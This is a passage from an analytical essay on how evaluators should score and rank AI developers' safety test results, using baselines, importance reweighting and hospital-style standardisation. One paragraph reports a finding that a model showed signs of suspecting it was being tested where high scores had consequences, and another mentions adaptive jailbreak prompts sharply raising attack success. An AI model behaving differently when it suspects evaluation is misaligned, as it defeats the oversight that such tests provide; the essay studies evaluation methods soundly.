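An evaluator could get closer to this in two ways. One is to make deployment depend on testing, for instance if a company buys a model only for uses in which the developer has had it tested. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that experiments on dangerous capabilities can steer deployment decisions, so such a link is plausible. But buyers and regulators would have to create it, and most evaluators have no power over either. The other way is to require results for every condition in which the developer offers its model. This seems more practical, but the evaluator then has to decide what score to give a developer that refuses, which a later section covers.

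The tested model also has to be the one people use. A developer that advertises its AILuminate results must keep the system prompt, weights and safety features the same as in the test, and must label any altered system as untested. Ghosh and colleagues write that breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban from the benchmark. However, the rule doesn't stop anyone from selling the tested system for an untested use.

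### Which comparison system to use

The choice of comparison system can affect the ranking only when developers choose which conditions to enter. If every developer enters every condition, the evaluator subtracts the same number from everyone's total, so the order stays the same. If the evaluator in the three-condition example wrongly set the third baseline at 55 instead of 40, the developer's result of 50 would count as a loss, and the developer would skip a condition where it beats the correct baseline by 10 points.

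A weak comparison system is probably the better choice for a ranking. Most developers would beat it in every condition, so they would want to enter them all. AILuminate's published results included an older model, OLMo v1.0, as a control, partly because its makers had optimised it less for safety than newer models. But a developer can beat a weak comparison system, and get credit for it, in a condition where people would be better off with another current model. That would be a serious fault in a score that decided who may deploy, but it is acceptable in a ranking because the better model will also have the higher score.

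Using old models for comparison also brings back the problem that a model can pass a safety test only because it is incapable. In a pilot test with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open systems seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. An old model asked to carry out a cyberattack may fail because it lacks the ability, and a scorer who counts only completed attacks would give it a near-perfect baseline. A far more capable model that refuses 97% of such requests would then score below that baseline, and its developer would leave that condition out. For dangerous tasks, the scorer should therefore record whether the comparison system refused or just failed.

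Attacks also make "the same condition" harder to define. Ghosh and colleagues describe preliminary work by PRISM Eval, which adapted its attack prompts to the system under test. The attacks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps, and attacks that worked on one system often worked less well on others. If the evaluator develops a fixed set of attacks by testing them on the comparison system, the baseline will be too low and every developer will appear to resist attacks well. Giving the attacker the same time and number of tries against each system would be fairer than using the same prompts.

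### Baselines for misuse

For some risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, the relevant baseline is what that person could do without the model, which no comparison system can supply. The difference is usually called uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring it by comparing the AI alone, people working with the AI, and people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. They criticise studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples and missing control groups, and argue that companies' methods differ too much for anyone to compare the results.

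Researchers can't ask participants to build a real weapon, so they use safer proxy tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a proxy if it predicts performance on similar tasks with, for example, an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. A proxy that barely meets this threshold accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks, which is a low bar for a score used to rank developers.

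Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio is easy to read and lets researchers compare tasks measured in different units. But if nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. The total gain uses differences, which remain finite but can make this case look trivial. A model that raises the success rate from 0% to 1% adds one point to the total, while one that raises it from 20% to 60% on a much less dangerous task adds 40. An evaluator who uses differences should therefore flag any task that people could do only with the model.

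Researchers also disagree about what uplift means. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and recommends deriving it from an explicit model of the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses a developer whose safety policy relies on "material uplift", which the developer would measure in controlled trials with and without its model. The policy never specifies how much uplift is material. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests dropping the phrase "human uplift study" and naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual instead. Evaluators could label their baselines in the same way with very little extra work, and the labels would show when two developers had measured their gains against different alternatives.

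Where trials are impossible, researchers rely on estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers with little or no AI as its baseline, asks experts how much AI would change each step of an attack, and combines their answers by simulation. But the baseline can be very uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the extra cyber harm due to AI under three assumed baselines, $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion. It treats the extra attacks as a fraction of existing ones, so the tenfold range in the baseline produces a tenfold range in estimated harm. A total score that included such estimates would mostly reflect the evaluator's assumptions. I would keep misuse estimates in a separate column until there are trials with proper control groups.

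### What a total can hide

Adding up gains assumes that a point of safety means the same thing in every condition. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared three safety benchmarks for AI agents on the same 18 models and found that they ranked the models differently. The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so this is not necessarily a fault in any of them. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe actions in the records of other agents, while AgentHarm tests whether the model itself complies with harmful requests. The study ran each model only once per benchmark, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Even so, the sum of a model's gains on R-Judge and AgentHarm would depend on how much the evaluator thinks a point on one is worth relative to a point on the other.

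The problem is worse when one kind of failure is catastrophic. Suppose the developer with a total gain of 27 has a model that does something disastrous once in every 10,000 runs of the third condition. This lowers the developer's result there by 0.01 points and its total to 26.99. A rival with no such failures and a total of 26.9 would still rank below it. The evaluator could count each disaster as 1,000 ordinary failures, which would lower the total by 10 points instead, but choosing the number 1,000 is a value judgement that can't be derived from test results.

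The developer would also have the wrong incentives. If it could either remove the disastrous failure or gain a tenth of a point on ordinary chats, it would raise its plain total more by improving the chats. The total gain has zero regret only when the outcomes in the sum already reflect what the evaluator cares about, including how bad the worst ones are.

A separate pass mark for catastrophic failures seems better than giving them a large weight in the score. A developer would be ranked only if it stayed within a fixed limit on these failures, and good chat results could not make up for exceeding the limit. The evaluator should also publish the result for each condition next to the total, as AILuminate does with its grades for individual hazards.

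A pass mark needs far more data than a ranking does. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 500 runs, and the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and that studies should be large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They would also not accept a non-significant result as evidence of safety, and would require researchers to set limits in advance and show that the effect lies within them. By that standard, a developer with no catastrophic failures in 500 runs has shown only that its failure rate is probably below 0.6%.

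## Reweighting every developer's results to the same mix of conditions

Total gain gives a developer a reason to enter every condition in which it beats the comparison system, but it can still rank developers in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues write it as a plain sum over cases, so it grows with the number of tests and depends on which tests it includes.

Developer A scores 8 points higher than the previous section's comparison system on chats and 20 points higher on agents, while developer B scores 6 and 10 points higher. If each runs 1,000 tests in its usual mix, A's models give 176 more safe responses than the comparison system would, and B's give 64 more. But if B runs 3,000 tests while A still runs 1,000, B's total rises to 192 and it ranks first.

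Dividing by the number of tests removes the advantage of running more tests, but not the effect of their mix. If A and B had each run 1,000 tests, with 90% chats for A and 90% agent tests for B, the totals would be 92 and 96. B would lead again because agent tests leave more room to beat the comparison system.

### What it means to preserve the order

Wang and colleagues formally define uniform and relative rank preservation, which the first section described in words. Let τₖ(*x*) be developer *k*'s gain in condition *x*, and let *Sₖ* be the highest score it can expect if it chooses which conditions to enter.

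- Uniform rank preservation: if τⱼ(*x*) ≥ τₖ(*x*) in every condition *x*, then *Sⱼ* ≥ *Sₖ*.
- Relative rank preservation: if E[τⱼ(*X*₀)] ≥ E[τₖ(*X*₀)], then *Sⱼ* ≥ *Sₖ*, where *X*₀ is a random condition from the reference population.

Both definitions compare scores after each developer has made its best choice, so the order has to be right even when developers respond to the score. The relative definition is harder to meet. A developer that is better in every condition is also better on average, so any score that preserves ranks relatively also preserves them uniformly. To meet the relative definition, a score must also correctly order pairs in which each developer is better in some conditions.

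Proposition 4 in the paper shows that total gain satisfies neither definition. In the proof, two developers have the same mix of conditions. One is better in every condition, but the other has enough extra cases to get a higher total gain. The first developer is better under either definition, so this one example shows that total gain fails both. B's 3,000 tests have the same effect as the extra cases.

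### How the weights work

The repair is to multiply the gain on each test by a weight *g*(*x*) that depends only on the condition:

score = Σ (*Yᵢ* − μ₀(*Xᵢ*)) *g*(*Xᵢ*), summed over the tests the developer enters

Any positive weights leave the incentive intact (Theorem 1). A developer that can enter whatever it likes still does best by entering every condition where it has a gain, because a positive weight can change the size of a gain but can't turn it into a loss. In the earlier example with gains of 2, 15 and 10 points, the developer enters all three conditions whatever the positive weights are. If a condition had zero weight, the developer would have no reason to care about it.

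The evaluator can therefore pick the weights that make the ranking right. Theorem 2 uses the reference share of each condition divided by the developer's tested share, and also divides by the number of tests:

*gₖ*(*x*) = (1/*nₖ*) × *P*₀(*x*) / *Pₖ*(*x*)

Developer *k* runs about *nₖPₖ*(*x*) tests in condition *x*, with an average gain of τₖ(*x*) per test. Multiplying the number of tests by the average gain and the weight leaves *P*₀(*x*)τₖ(*x*), because the developer's total number of tests, *nₖ*, and its own mix, *Pₖ*(*x*), cancel. Summing over all conditions gives the developer's average gain across the reference population, which is what the relative definition compares.

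Statisticians call this importance weighting. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) applies it to AI benchmarks. Its example is a reasoning test with 60% algebra, 20% geometry and 20% combinatorics, for a model whose users ask about all three equally often. So each algebra question gets a weight of 5/9, and each of the others gets 5/3.

Suppose the reference population for A and B is half chats and half agent tests. The weights in the table are not divided by the number of tests, so a test with a weight of 1 counts once.

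| Developer | Condition | Tests | Tested share | Weight | Weighted tests | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chat | 200 | 20% | 2.5 | 500 | 98% |
| A | Agent | 800 | 80% | 0.625 | 500 | 80% |
| B | Chat | 900 | 90% | 0.556 | 500 | 96% |
| B | Agent | 100 | 10% | 5 | 500 | 70% |

After reweighting, A scores 89% and B 83%, compared with raw scores of 83.6% and 93.4%. The 6-point gap matches the difference between their total gains of 14 and 8 points, so the evaluator can rank developers by their reweighted safety rates when every developer has covered every condition.

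One common variant of the formula would restore the incentive to leave conditions out, which the previous section removed. Truong and Koyejo divide by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate more stable. This doesn't change the score if every condition has tests and the weights come from the actual counts. But if A drops its chat tests, its score under Theorem 2 falls from 14 to 10, because half the reference population now contributes nothing. If the evaluator divides by the sum of the weights, the score instead rises to 20, A's average gain on the tests it kept.

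### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues assume a common baseline, meaning that similar patients who are turned away fare the same whichever hospital turned them away. For AI, this requires the evaluator to use the same comparison system for every developer. If developer A measured its gain against web search and developer B against an old model, no weights would make the two gains comparable.

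They also assume that each developer can choose freely, but a small developer might not be able to afford every test. If A could pay only for chats, it would score 0.5 × 8 = 4 points against B's 8 and rank below B, even though B is worse in both conditions. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running the tests or paying for them.

The relative definition, unlike the uniform one, requires gains to be nonnegative, because developers could otherwise hide losses by leaving out conditions. A later section covers this.

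Finally, every developer needs some tests in every condition of the reference population, since the weight for an untested condition would require dividing by zero. The wording of Theorem 2 is misleading because it states the converse. It requires the developer's mix to be absolutely continuous with respect to the reference population, which for a finite list of conditions means that the developer runs no tests outside the reference. Such tests would do no harm, since they would get a weight of zero. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) correctly requires tests in every reference condition and notes that this keeps the weights finite, and *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) does the same for scores weighted by deployment.

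The theorem still holds, because Wang and colleagues assume elsewhere that all the populations have the same support, meaning they contain the same kinds of case. But an evaluator who checked only the condition in the theorem could try to rank B without any agent tests.

Reweighting corrects only the mix of conditions. Truong and Koyejo distinguish a change in which questions people ask from a change in how the model answers the same question. If a developer retrains its model or changes the system prompt, its old results describe a different system, and the evaluator needs new tests. The evaluator also needs new tests for conditions missing from the record, which the next section covers.

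### What the weights cost in precision

Half of B's score depends on 100 agent tests, each of which counts five times. A few lucky results there would move the score a lot. A standard warning sign is the effective sample size, roughly the number of unweighted tests that would carry as much information:

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

A's effective sample size is 1,000² / (200 × 2.5² + 800 × 0.625²) = 640. B's is 360, so reweighting has in effect removed almost two thirds of B's tests.

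The formula is only approximate because it treats all results as equally variable. In this example, agent results vary much more than chat results, since a rate of 70% or 80% produces more random variation than one of 96% or 98%. The actual standard errors are about 0.9 points for A and 2.3 for B. A's 1,000 tests are as precise as about 1,200 evenly split ones, because A ran most of its tests on agent tasks, where results vary most. B's 1,000 tests are only as precise as about 230 evenly split ones. An evaluator should use the effective sample size to spot imprecise results but publish the standard error.

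A's lead of 6 points has a standard error of about 2.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. A is very probably ahead, but the lead could be small or large. If A and B had attempted the same tasks, the evaluator could calculate the difference between their scores on each task and reweight those differences. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* does this for pairs of models, which can be more precise than estimating each model separately.

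Some statisticians would not publish a ranking. Varewyck, Goetghebeur and colleagues (2014), in *On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance*, call ranking on the estimate alone dangerous, because large differences in rank can correspond to small differences in risk and the uncertainty is often substantial. They label a hospital high-risk or low-risk only if there is good evidence that it differs from the average by a margin that matters, such as 20%. On the reference mix, A fails 11% of tests and B 17%, with an average of 14%. At their example level of evidence, neither developer would get a label. This rule seems too cautious for a buyer who has to choose between A and B, but reasonable for a regulator deciding whom to investigate.

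### When a condition has few tests or none

The best remedy is to run more tests in the conditions that contribute most to the standard error. Another 400 agent tests would cut B's standard error from 2.3 points to 1.1, while another 400 chats would hardly change it.

An easier remedy is to cap the weights. Truong and Koyejo describe this as trading bias for lower variance, and the bias pulls the score back towards the developer's own mix. Suppose the evaluator caps all weights at 2 and divides by the sum of the capped weights. A then scores 88.0% and B 88.6%, so B is first again. Capping makes sense for someone who wants a stable estimate of a single model's safety, but in a ranking it favours developers with few tests in the conditions where they are weak. An evaluator that caps weights should at least also show the ranking without the cap.

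The evaluator can also use a statistical model to estimate results for conditions with little data. Varewyck and colleagues compared several such methods in simulations and on death rates after strokes at 90 Swedish hospitals. A common choice, the mixed-effects model, pulls each hospital's estimate towards the overall average, especially for the smallest hospitals. This made it much worse at detecting small hospitals with unusual results. In a safety ranking, it would also give worse-than-average developers a reason to run fewer tests, because they could then look closer to average.

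The doubly robust estimator combines predictions with weights. It takes a model's prediction for each test and adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the tests that took place. Truong and Koyejo give the standard proof that the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are correct. In an empty condition, however, there are no errors to average, so the result depends entirely on the prediction. Varewyck and colleagues give the example of two hospitals, one with patients over 60 and the other with none. A model will still predict how each would do with the other's patients, and the standard errors may not show that these predictions are guesswork.

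Ignoring an empty condition is worse. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) describes two hospitals. The first has 20 deaths per 100 children, 10 per 100 adults and 20 per 100 elderly patients. The second admits no children and has 12 deaths per 100 adults and 24 per 100 elderly patients, so it is 20% worse for both groups. If children and the elderly are each a quarter of the reference population, the standardised death rates are 15 per 100 for the first hospital and 12 for the second. The second looks 20% better because its empty group counts as no deaths. Rescaling its remaining weights to add up to 1 raises its rate to 16, which is only 7% worse than the first hospital's.

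A score that adds up failures has the same flaw, since a missing condition adds no failures. A score that adds up gains counts a missing condition as no gain, which hurts the developer's score. This is another reason to prefer gains when a condition might be missing.

When test conditions are recorded in detail, some combinations of conditions will usually have no tests. Nicholl and colleagues modelled about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, using over 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. Every hospital had some combinations with no patients, and the usable weights often added up to less than 0.8. Four scaffolds, ten languages, twelve hazards and safeguards on or off would alone make 960 combinations, and no developer in the example has more than 1,000 tests.

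To solve this, they pooled the data from all hospitals, predicted each patient's risk of death, sorted the patients by risk into bands with roughly equal numbers of deaths, and reweighted the bands. Ten bands were enough, since they ranked the hospitals in nearly the same order as 25 bands did (rank correlation 0.998). Two of the eight worst hospitals under ordinary reweighting with rescaled weights were not among the worst 40 under the new method.

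An AI evaluator could sort tests by difficulty in the same way. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) similarly groups prompts by the average performance of all the models, and when some prompts drop out, it restores each group to its original share. Averaging over models prevents a prompt from counting as hard only because one model did badly on it.

But two conditions of equal average difficulty may not be equally hard for a particular developer. In Gringras's scaffolding experiments, map-reduce made Llama 4 better on sycophancy and Opus 4.6 worse. A developer could also concentrate on the conditions within a band that suit it, so grouping is safest when the evaluator picks the tests.

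If none of these remedies works, the developer should get no rank, or a rank only for the conditions it has covered, under a label such as "chat only". An empty condition matters more the larger its share of the reference population. A condition that makes up 2% can move a safety rate by at most 2 points, so leaving it empty couldn't reverse A's 6-point lead. One that makes up half could move the rate by up to 50 points, which is enough to reverse almost any lead.

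### Why indirect standardisation does not support comparisons

The method described so far is direct standardisation, which weights each developer's results by the same mix of conditions. Hospital statisticians often use indirect standardisation instead. They keep each hospital's own mix of patients and compare its deaths with the number expected if those patients had died at standard rates. The result is usually a standardised mortality ratio (SMR), which is observed deaths divided by expected deaths, often multiplied by 100. This method doesn't need a hospital's results for each separate condition, so small and empty groups cause far less trouble.

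But two hospitals' standardized mortality ratios (SMRs) are based on different mixes of patients, so one hospital can look worse than the other even when their care is identical. Nicholl and colleagues give an example in which 80% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients die at both hospitals, compared with standard rates of 90% and 10%. The hospital with 40% high-risk patients has an SMR of 105, and the one with 30% has an SMR of 112.

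A ratio and a difference can rank the same hospitals in opposite orders. In an example from Varewyck and colleagues, two hospitals both have death rates of 1% for mild cases and 10% for severe ones, but one treats mostly mild cases and the other mostly severe. The hospital with mostly mild cases has the better SMR (0.84 against 0.93), but the other has the better difference between observed and expected deaths (0.63 percentage points below expectation against 0.37). Direct standardisation gives both hospitals the same death rate of 6.7%.

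The comparison system fails 10% of chats and 40% of agent tests, so we can use those rates to calculate the expected failures for A and B. A then fails 0.48 times as often as expected and B 0.51 times, which happens to be the right order. If chats had made up 10% of A's tests and 95% of B's, the ratios would be 0.49 and 0.46, and B would rank first despite being worse in both conditions. Indirect standardisation can therefore misrank two developers even when one is better in every condition.

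The two methods often agree on real hospital data. Nicholl and colleagues found that their risk bands gave almost the same results as SMRs. *Evaluating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance Using Large-Scale Data on Mortality Rates of Patients* compared directly standardised rates with a weighted version of indirect ones for intensive care patients, and found correlations between 0.993 and 0.997. It defends the indirect method as a worthwhile alternative because that method reflects which patients go to which hospital. AI evaluators probably can't count on the same agreement. General hospitals treat broadly similar populations, whereas one AI developer may test mostly chats and another mostly agents, and both can change their mix to improve their score.

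Indirect standardisation is still the right method for measuring how a hospital does with the patients it has. Varewyck and colleagues therefore recommend it to policymakers deciding where spending on improvement would do the most good. Direct standardisation may judge a hospital on patients it is unlikely ever to treat. Likewise, a company that wants to know whether A's coding agent is safe enough for its programmers doesn't need A's results on chats.

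### Choosing the reference population

Wang and colleagues point out that any set of scores prioritizes some populations, even if nobody says so. Someone still has to choose the reference population, but stating it makes that priority visible.

The obvious way to set the mix is by expected use. If 80% of what people do with these models is chat, chats should make up 80% of the mix. The same figure has to apply to every developer. If the evaluator weighted each developer by what its own users do, B's mix would go back to 90% chats.

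Usage figures are also often lopsided. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests language models for bias in requests that would shift power, weights its 24 models by how many requests they receive. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, gets 40% of the weight, so the effective number of models is only 5.3. Repeating the analysis without it raised the effective number to 12.4, and the results on nationality, AI agents and the range between languages held. *PowerBench* kept the model in its main results because the imbalance in traffic is real. A safety evaluator could likewise keep a dominant condition at its true share and publish the ranking without it as a check.

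A more serious drawback of expected use is that it gives little weight to small groups of people who could come to great harm. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much safety depends on who is asking. They wrote questions about health and personal finance based on Reddit posts and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, covering things like income, debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer from 1 to 7, once with no information about the user and once with the profile.

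Without a profile, answers scored about 5, or "safe". When the judge knew the user was highly vulnerable, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users of medium vulnerability, health answers scored about a point lower than without a profile, and financial answers scored about the same. For users of low vulnerability, scores stayed the same or rose. The pattern appeared in all three models.

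Users might supply the missing facts themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five of them to the question. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still a point below the rating from a judge who knew nothing about the user. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and the facts users said they would be most likely to mention.

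These figures are rough because nobody checked the judge against human experts, and each combination of vulnerability level and topic had only three profiles. The study also doesn't show that vulnerability changes the order of developers, since the scores of all three models fell. But it does show that if the judge never knew who the user was, an evaluator can't reweight old ratings to represent vulnerable users and needs to have the answers rated again. An average can also hide harm. If a tenth of users are highly vulnerable, a fall of 2 points for them lowers the overall score by only 0.2, so the evaluator should publish the results for highly vulnerable users separately.

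A reference population can also account for severity. Suppose 80% of use is chat and 20% is agents, but an agent failure does four times as much harm as a chat failure. Counting each agent test four times gives chats a weight of 0.8 × 1 and agents a weight of 0.2 × 4, an even split. By Theorem 1, positive weights like these preserve the incentive to enter every condition. The factor of four is again a value judgement, and the evaluator still needs the separate pass mark for catastrophic failures.

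### How much the order depends on the choice

Suppose developer C has improved its agents since the first section and is now safe in 99% of chats and 75% of agent tests, and a new developer D is safe in 95% and 85%. If *p* is the share of chats, C leads D when 99*p* + 75(1 − *p*) is greater than 95*p* + 85(1 − *p*), which is when *p* exceeds 10/14, or about 71%. Adding A and B gives this table:

| Share of chats in the reference | A | B | C | D |
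|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.6% | 75.2% | 79.8% | **87.0%** |
| 50% | 89.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% | **90.0%** |
| 80% | **94.4%** | 90.8% | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| 90% | 96.2% | 93.4% | **96.6%** | 94.0% |

D leads when chats make up less than 62.5% of the mix, A leads from there to about 83%, and C leads above that. Weighting by use alone (80% chats) puts A first and D third. Counting each agent failure four times makes the mix an even split, which puts D first. Every developer except B could therefore argue in good faith for a mix that makes it the winner. B never leads because A and C beat it in both conditions.

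Evidence on real models is mixed. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) scored 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, under three mixes fixed in advance. One gave each subject equal weight, another weighted subjects by their number of questions, and the last doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The scores changed but the ranking did not. The two best models were about 10 points apart under every mix, so only a drastic change to the mix would have swapped them.

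*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found more movement in the rankings when it built 1,000-question test sets in four ways, 100 times. The choice of method could change a model's rank or reverse the order of two models even when the overall ranking stayed similar. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of whether models can spot illicit transactions, reweighting a reduced data set to match the full population changed which model ranked first. The rank correlation between the weighted and unweighted rankings was 0.64 on one data set and 0.94 on another. The change in leader may not mean much, because the best model's weighted score was 0.2525%, and flagging every transaction would have scored 0.2460%.

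None of these are safety tests, but Gringras's figures allow a similar check. DeepSeek leads Llama 4 by 3.2 points without a scaffold but trails it by 12.8 under map-reduce. In a reference population made up of these two configurations, Llama 4 therefore ranks above DeepSeek once map-reduce exceeds 20% of the mix. Opus leads in both configurations, so a claim that it ranks first is much safer than any claim about the order of DeepSeek and Llama 4.

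The evaluator should fix the reference population before seeing any results, because anyone who has seen the table above can choose the mix to decide who wins. It should also publish the shares at which the ranking changes. A company whose usage is 90% chats could then see that C is its best choice, even if the official ranking assumes an even split and puts D first.

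## When the developer knows about conditions the evaluator cannot see

Reweighting corrects only for recorded conditions. In the earlier example of unrecorded task length, B beat A on agent tests by 90% to 80% only because all of B's tasks were short. Reweighting to half chats and half agent tests gives A 89% and B 93%, so B still ranks first. If half of B's agent tasks were long, it would score only 83%. Reweighting corrects the mix of chats and agent tests, but it gives every agent test the same weight because task length wasn't recorded.

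A developer probably knows about many conditions like this. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns that test tasks or their answers may have appeared in a model's training data, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for the second problem in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a set-up where high scores could have bad consequences for it, 52% of samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test, compared with 0% of control samples. Apollo could see this only by reading the model's reasoning, because the answers themselves looked fine.

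### The gap between two baselines

Wang and colleagues add hidden conditions to their hospital model. The principal still sees the recorded characteristics *X*, but the agent also sees *U*, which the principal doesn't. The principal's baseline μ₀(*x*) is an average over everything hidden, while the agent knows the exact baseline μ₀(*x*, *u*). The measure of information asymmetry is the average distance between them:

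γ = E|μ₀(*X*) − μ₀(*X*, *U*)|

This is already a favourable case, because it assumes that the principal's baseline is right on average for each recorded condition.

Suppose the comparison system is safe in 90% of an easy half of agent tasks and 70% of a hard half, and only the developers know which tasks are which. The evaluator uses the overall rate, 80%, as the baseline. This baseline is 10 points off in both halves, so γ is 10. If the rates were 81% and 79%, γ would be 1 and the developers' extra knowledge would hardly matter.

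Developer E scores 85% in the easy half and 75% in the hard half, which is 5 points worse than the comparison system on easy tasks and 5 points better on hard ones. Developer F scores 92% and 72%, beating the comparison system by 2 points in both halves. The table shows the gains across all agent tasks if people use the comparison system wherever a developer doesn't enter.

| Developer and tasks entered | Gain the evaluator sees | True gain |
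|---|---|---|
| E, easy half only | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| E, hard half only | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| E, both halves | 0 | 0 |
| F, both halves | +2 | +2 |
| F, easy half only | +6 | +1 |

E gets its best score by entering only the easy half, which is where it does harm. It then ranks above F if F enters everything, even though F makes both halves safer. F can rank above E again by leaving out the hard half too, but this halves the good it does. The total gain, which had zero regret when the evaluator knew every baseline, now gives both developers an incentive to make the wrong choice.

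### What the theorem limits

E's regret is 5 points, because it caused a loss of 2.5 when its best choice would have produced a gain of 2.5. Theorem 3 says regret can be at most 2γ, which is 20 here. The proof relies on the score differing from true welfare by at most γ for any choice of tasks. The score can therefore overstate the welfare from the developer's favourite choice by up to γ and understate the welfare from the best choice by up to γ, so regret is at most 2γ.

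Proposition 5 gives examples in which regret comes arbitrarily close to γ. In a version that uses the same two halves, a developer scores 80.2% in the easy half and 79.8% in the hard half. It appears to gain 0.2 points on easy tasks and lose 0.2 on hard ones, so it enters only the easy half. It actually loses 9.8 points there and misses a 9.8-point gain on the hard tasks. Its total regret is 9.8, close to the maximum, even though it looks almost identical to the baseline.

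The factor of two in Theorem 3 is unnecessary. If a task is in both the developer's choice and the best choice, its baseline error affects both equally and cancels. Only tasks in one choice but not the other can cause regret, and each adds at most its own baseline error. Regret is therefore at most γ, or 10 points in the example, and Proposition 5 shows that no smaller limit holds in general. Wang and colleagues don't give this tighter version, but it follows from the quantities in their proof.

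The limit gets weaker if the evaluator takes its baseline from the developer. Wang and colleagues consider a principal that estimates untreated outcomes from the patients a hospital turned away, so the hospital's choices shift the baseline. Similarly, an AI developer could supply the comparison system's results itself. If E supplied results only from the hard half, the baseline would drop to 70, and E's easy tasks would each show a gain of 15 points instead of 5. The paper's limit then depends on the largest difference between hidden conditions, which is 20 points here, and the limit rises to 40.

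These results all limit lost welfare, but they don't prove that the ranking stays correct, and it can be wrong even when γ is zero. Suppose the comparison system is safe in 60% of agent tasks, whether short or long, so the evaluator's baseline is exactly right. A, with its even split of short and long tasks, shows a gain of 20 points on agent tasks, while B, with only short tasks, shows 30, even though A is better at both lengths. Showing that γ is small gives an evaluator good evidence about incentives, but the evaluator still has to find out whether developers faced the same hidden mix.

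### How recording more can make things worse

Wang and colleagues also ran their simulations with information missing. In the stroke data, hospitals chose whether to add high-dose heparin, a blood thinner, to aspirin, and outcomes ranged from −4 to 3. Regret was 0.0741 when the principal scored hospitals on total gain but knew nothing about the patients, and it rose to 0.0891 when the principal adjusted the baseline for age and sex. In both cases, hospitals treated about half of the patients, compared with 19% under full information, and patients were worse off than if nobody had received heparin.

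The raw average did better than either, with regret of only 0.0251. It leads the hospital to treat almost nobody, which does little harm when heparin would help just 1,360 of 7,264 patients. In the horse data, where surgery could do more good, total gain still did better, with regret of 0.0476 with or without the horse's age, against 0.1477 for the average outcome. Two simulations can't show how often partial adjustment hurts, but they show that a score that is better when the evaluator has full information can be worse when some is missing.

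In a small example of how partial adjustment can backfire, half of the tasks are chats and the rest are agent tasks, some easy and some hard. If the evaluator records nothing, the baseline is 80 for every task. If it records whether each task is a chat or an agent task, but not its difficulty, the baseline is 85 for chats and 75 for agent tasks.

| Kind of task | Share | Comparison system | Developer | True gain | Gain seen, nothing recorded | Gain seen, chat or agent recorded |
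|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 50% | 85 | 90 | +5 | +10 | +5 |
| Easy agent | 25% | 90 | 78 | −12 | −2 | +3 |
| Hard agent | 25% | 60 | 70 | +10 | −10 | −5 |

When nothing is recorded, the developer enters only the chats, and regret is 2.5 because it misses the hard agent tasks. Regret rises to 5.5 with the extra record, because the developer also enters the easy agent tasks, where it does harm. It enters them because the hard tasks lower the agent baseline to 75, far below the right level for the easy ones.

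Evaluators should still record conditions, starting with the ones that change the baseline most. Wang and colleagues ranked the 20 characteristics in the stroke data by how small γ would be if the principal knew only that characteristic, then added them in that order. Regret fell substantially before they had added half of them. They suggest that a regulator could use rough estimates of γ in the same way to choose what to measure.

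### Publishing a range of ranks

An evaluator who can't see a condition can still assume a limit on its effect and work out which ranks are possible within that limit. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Wang and colleagues suggest it could help design more robust scores, but they don't apply it to ranks, so what follows is an extension and not an established method.

With an even split of chats and agent tasks, developers A, B, C and D score 89%, 83%, 87% and 90%. The reference population should have equal numbers of short and long agent tasks, but nobody recorded task length. If models are 24 points safer on short tasks than on long ones, and each developer's share of short tasks was between 40% and 60%, an agent score could be off by up to 24 × 0.1 = 2.4 points, and the overall score by half that, or 1.2 points.

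Each developer now has an interval instead of a single score. D's runs from 88.8 to 91.2 and A's from 87.8 to 90.2. A developer's best possible rank is one more than the number of rivals whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is the total number of developers minus the number whose whole interval lies below its own.

| Assumed share of short tasks | Possible error in score | A | B | C | D |
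|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 40% to 60% | ±1.2 | 1–3 | 4 | 2–3 | 1–2 |
| 30% to 70% | ±2.4 | 1–3 | 3–4 | 1–4 | 1–3 |
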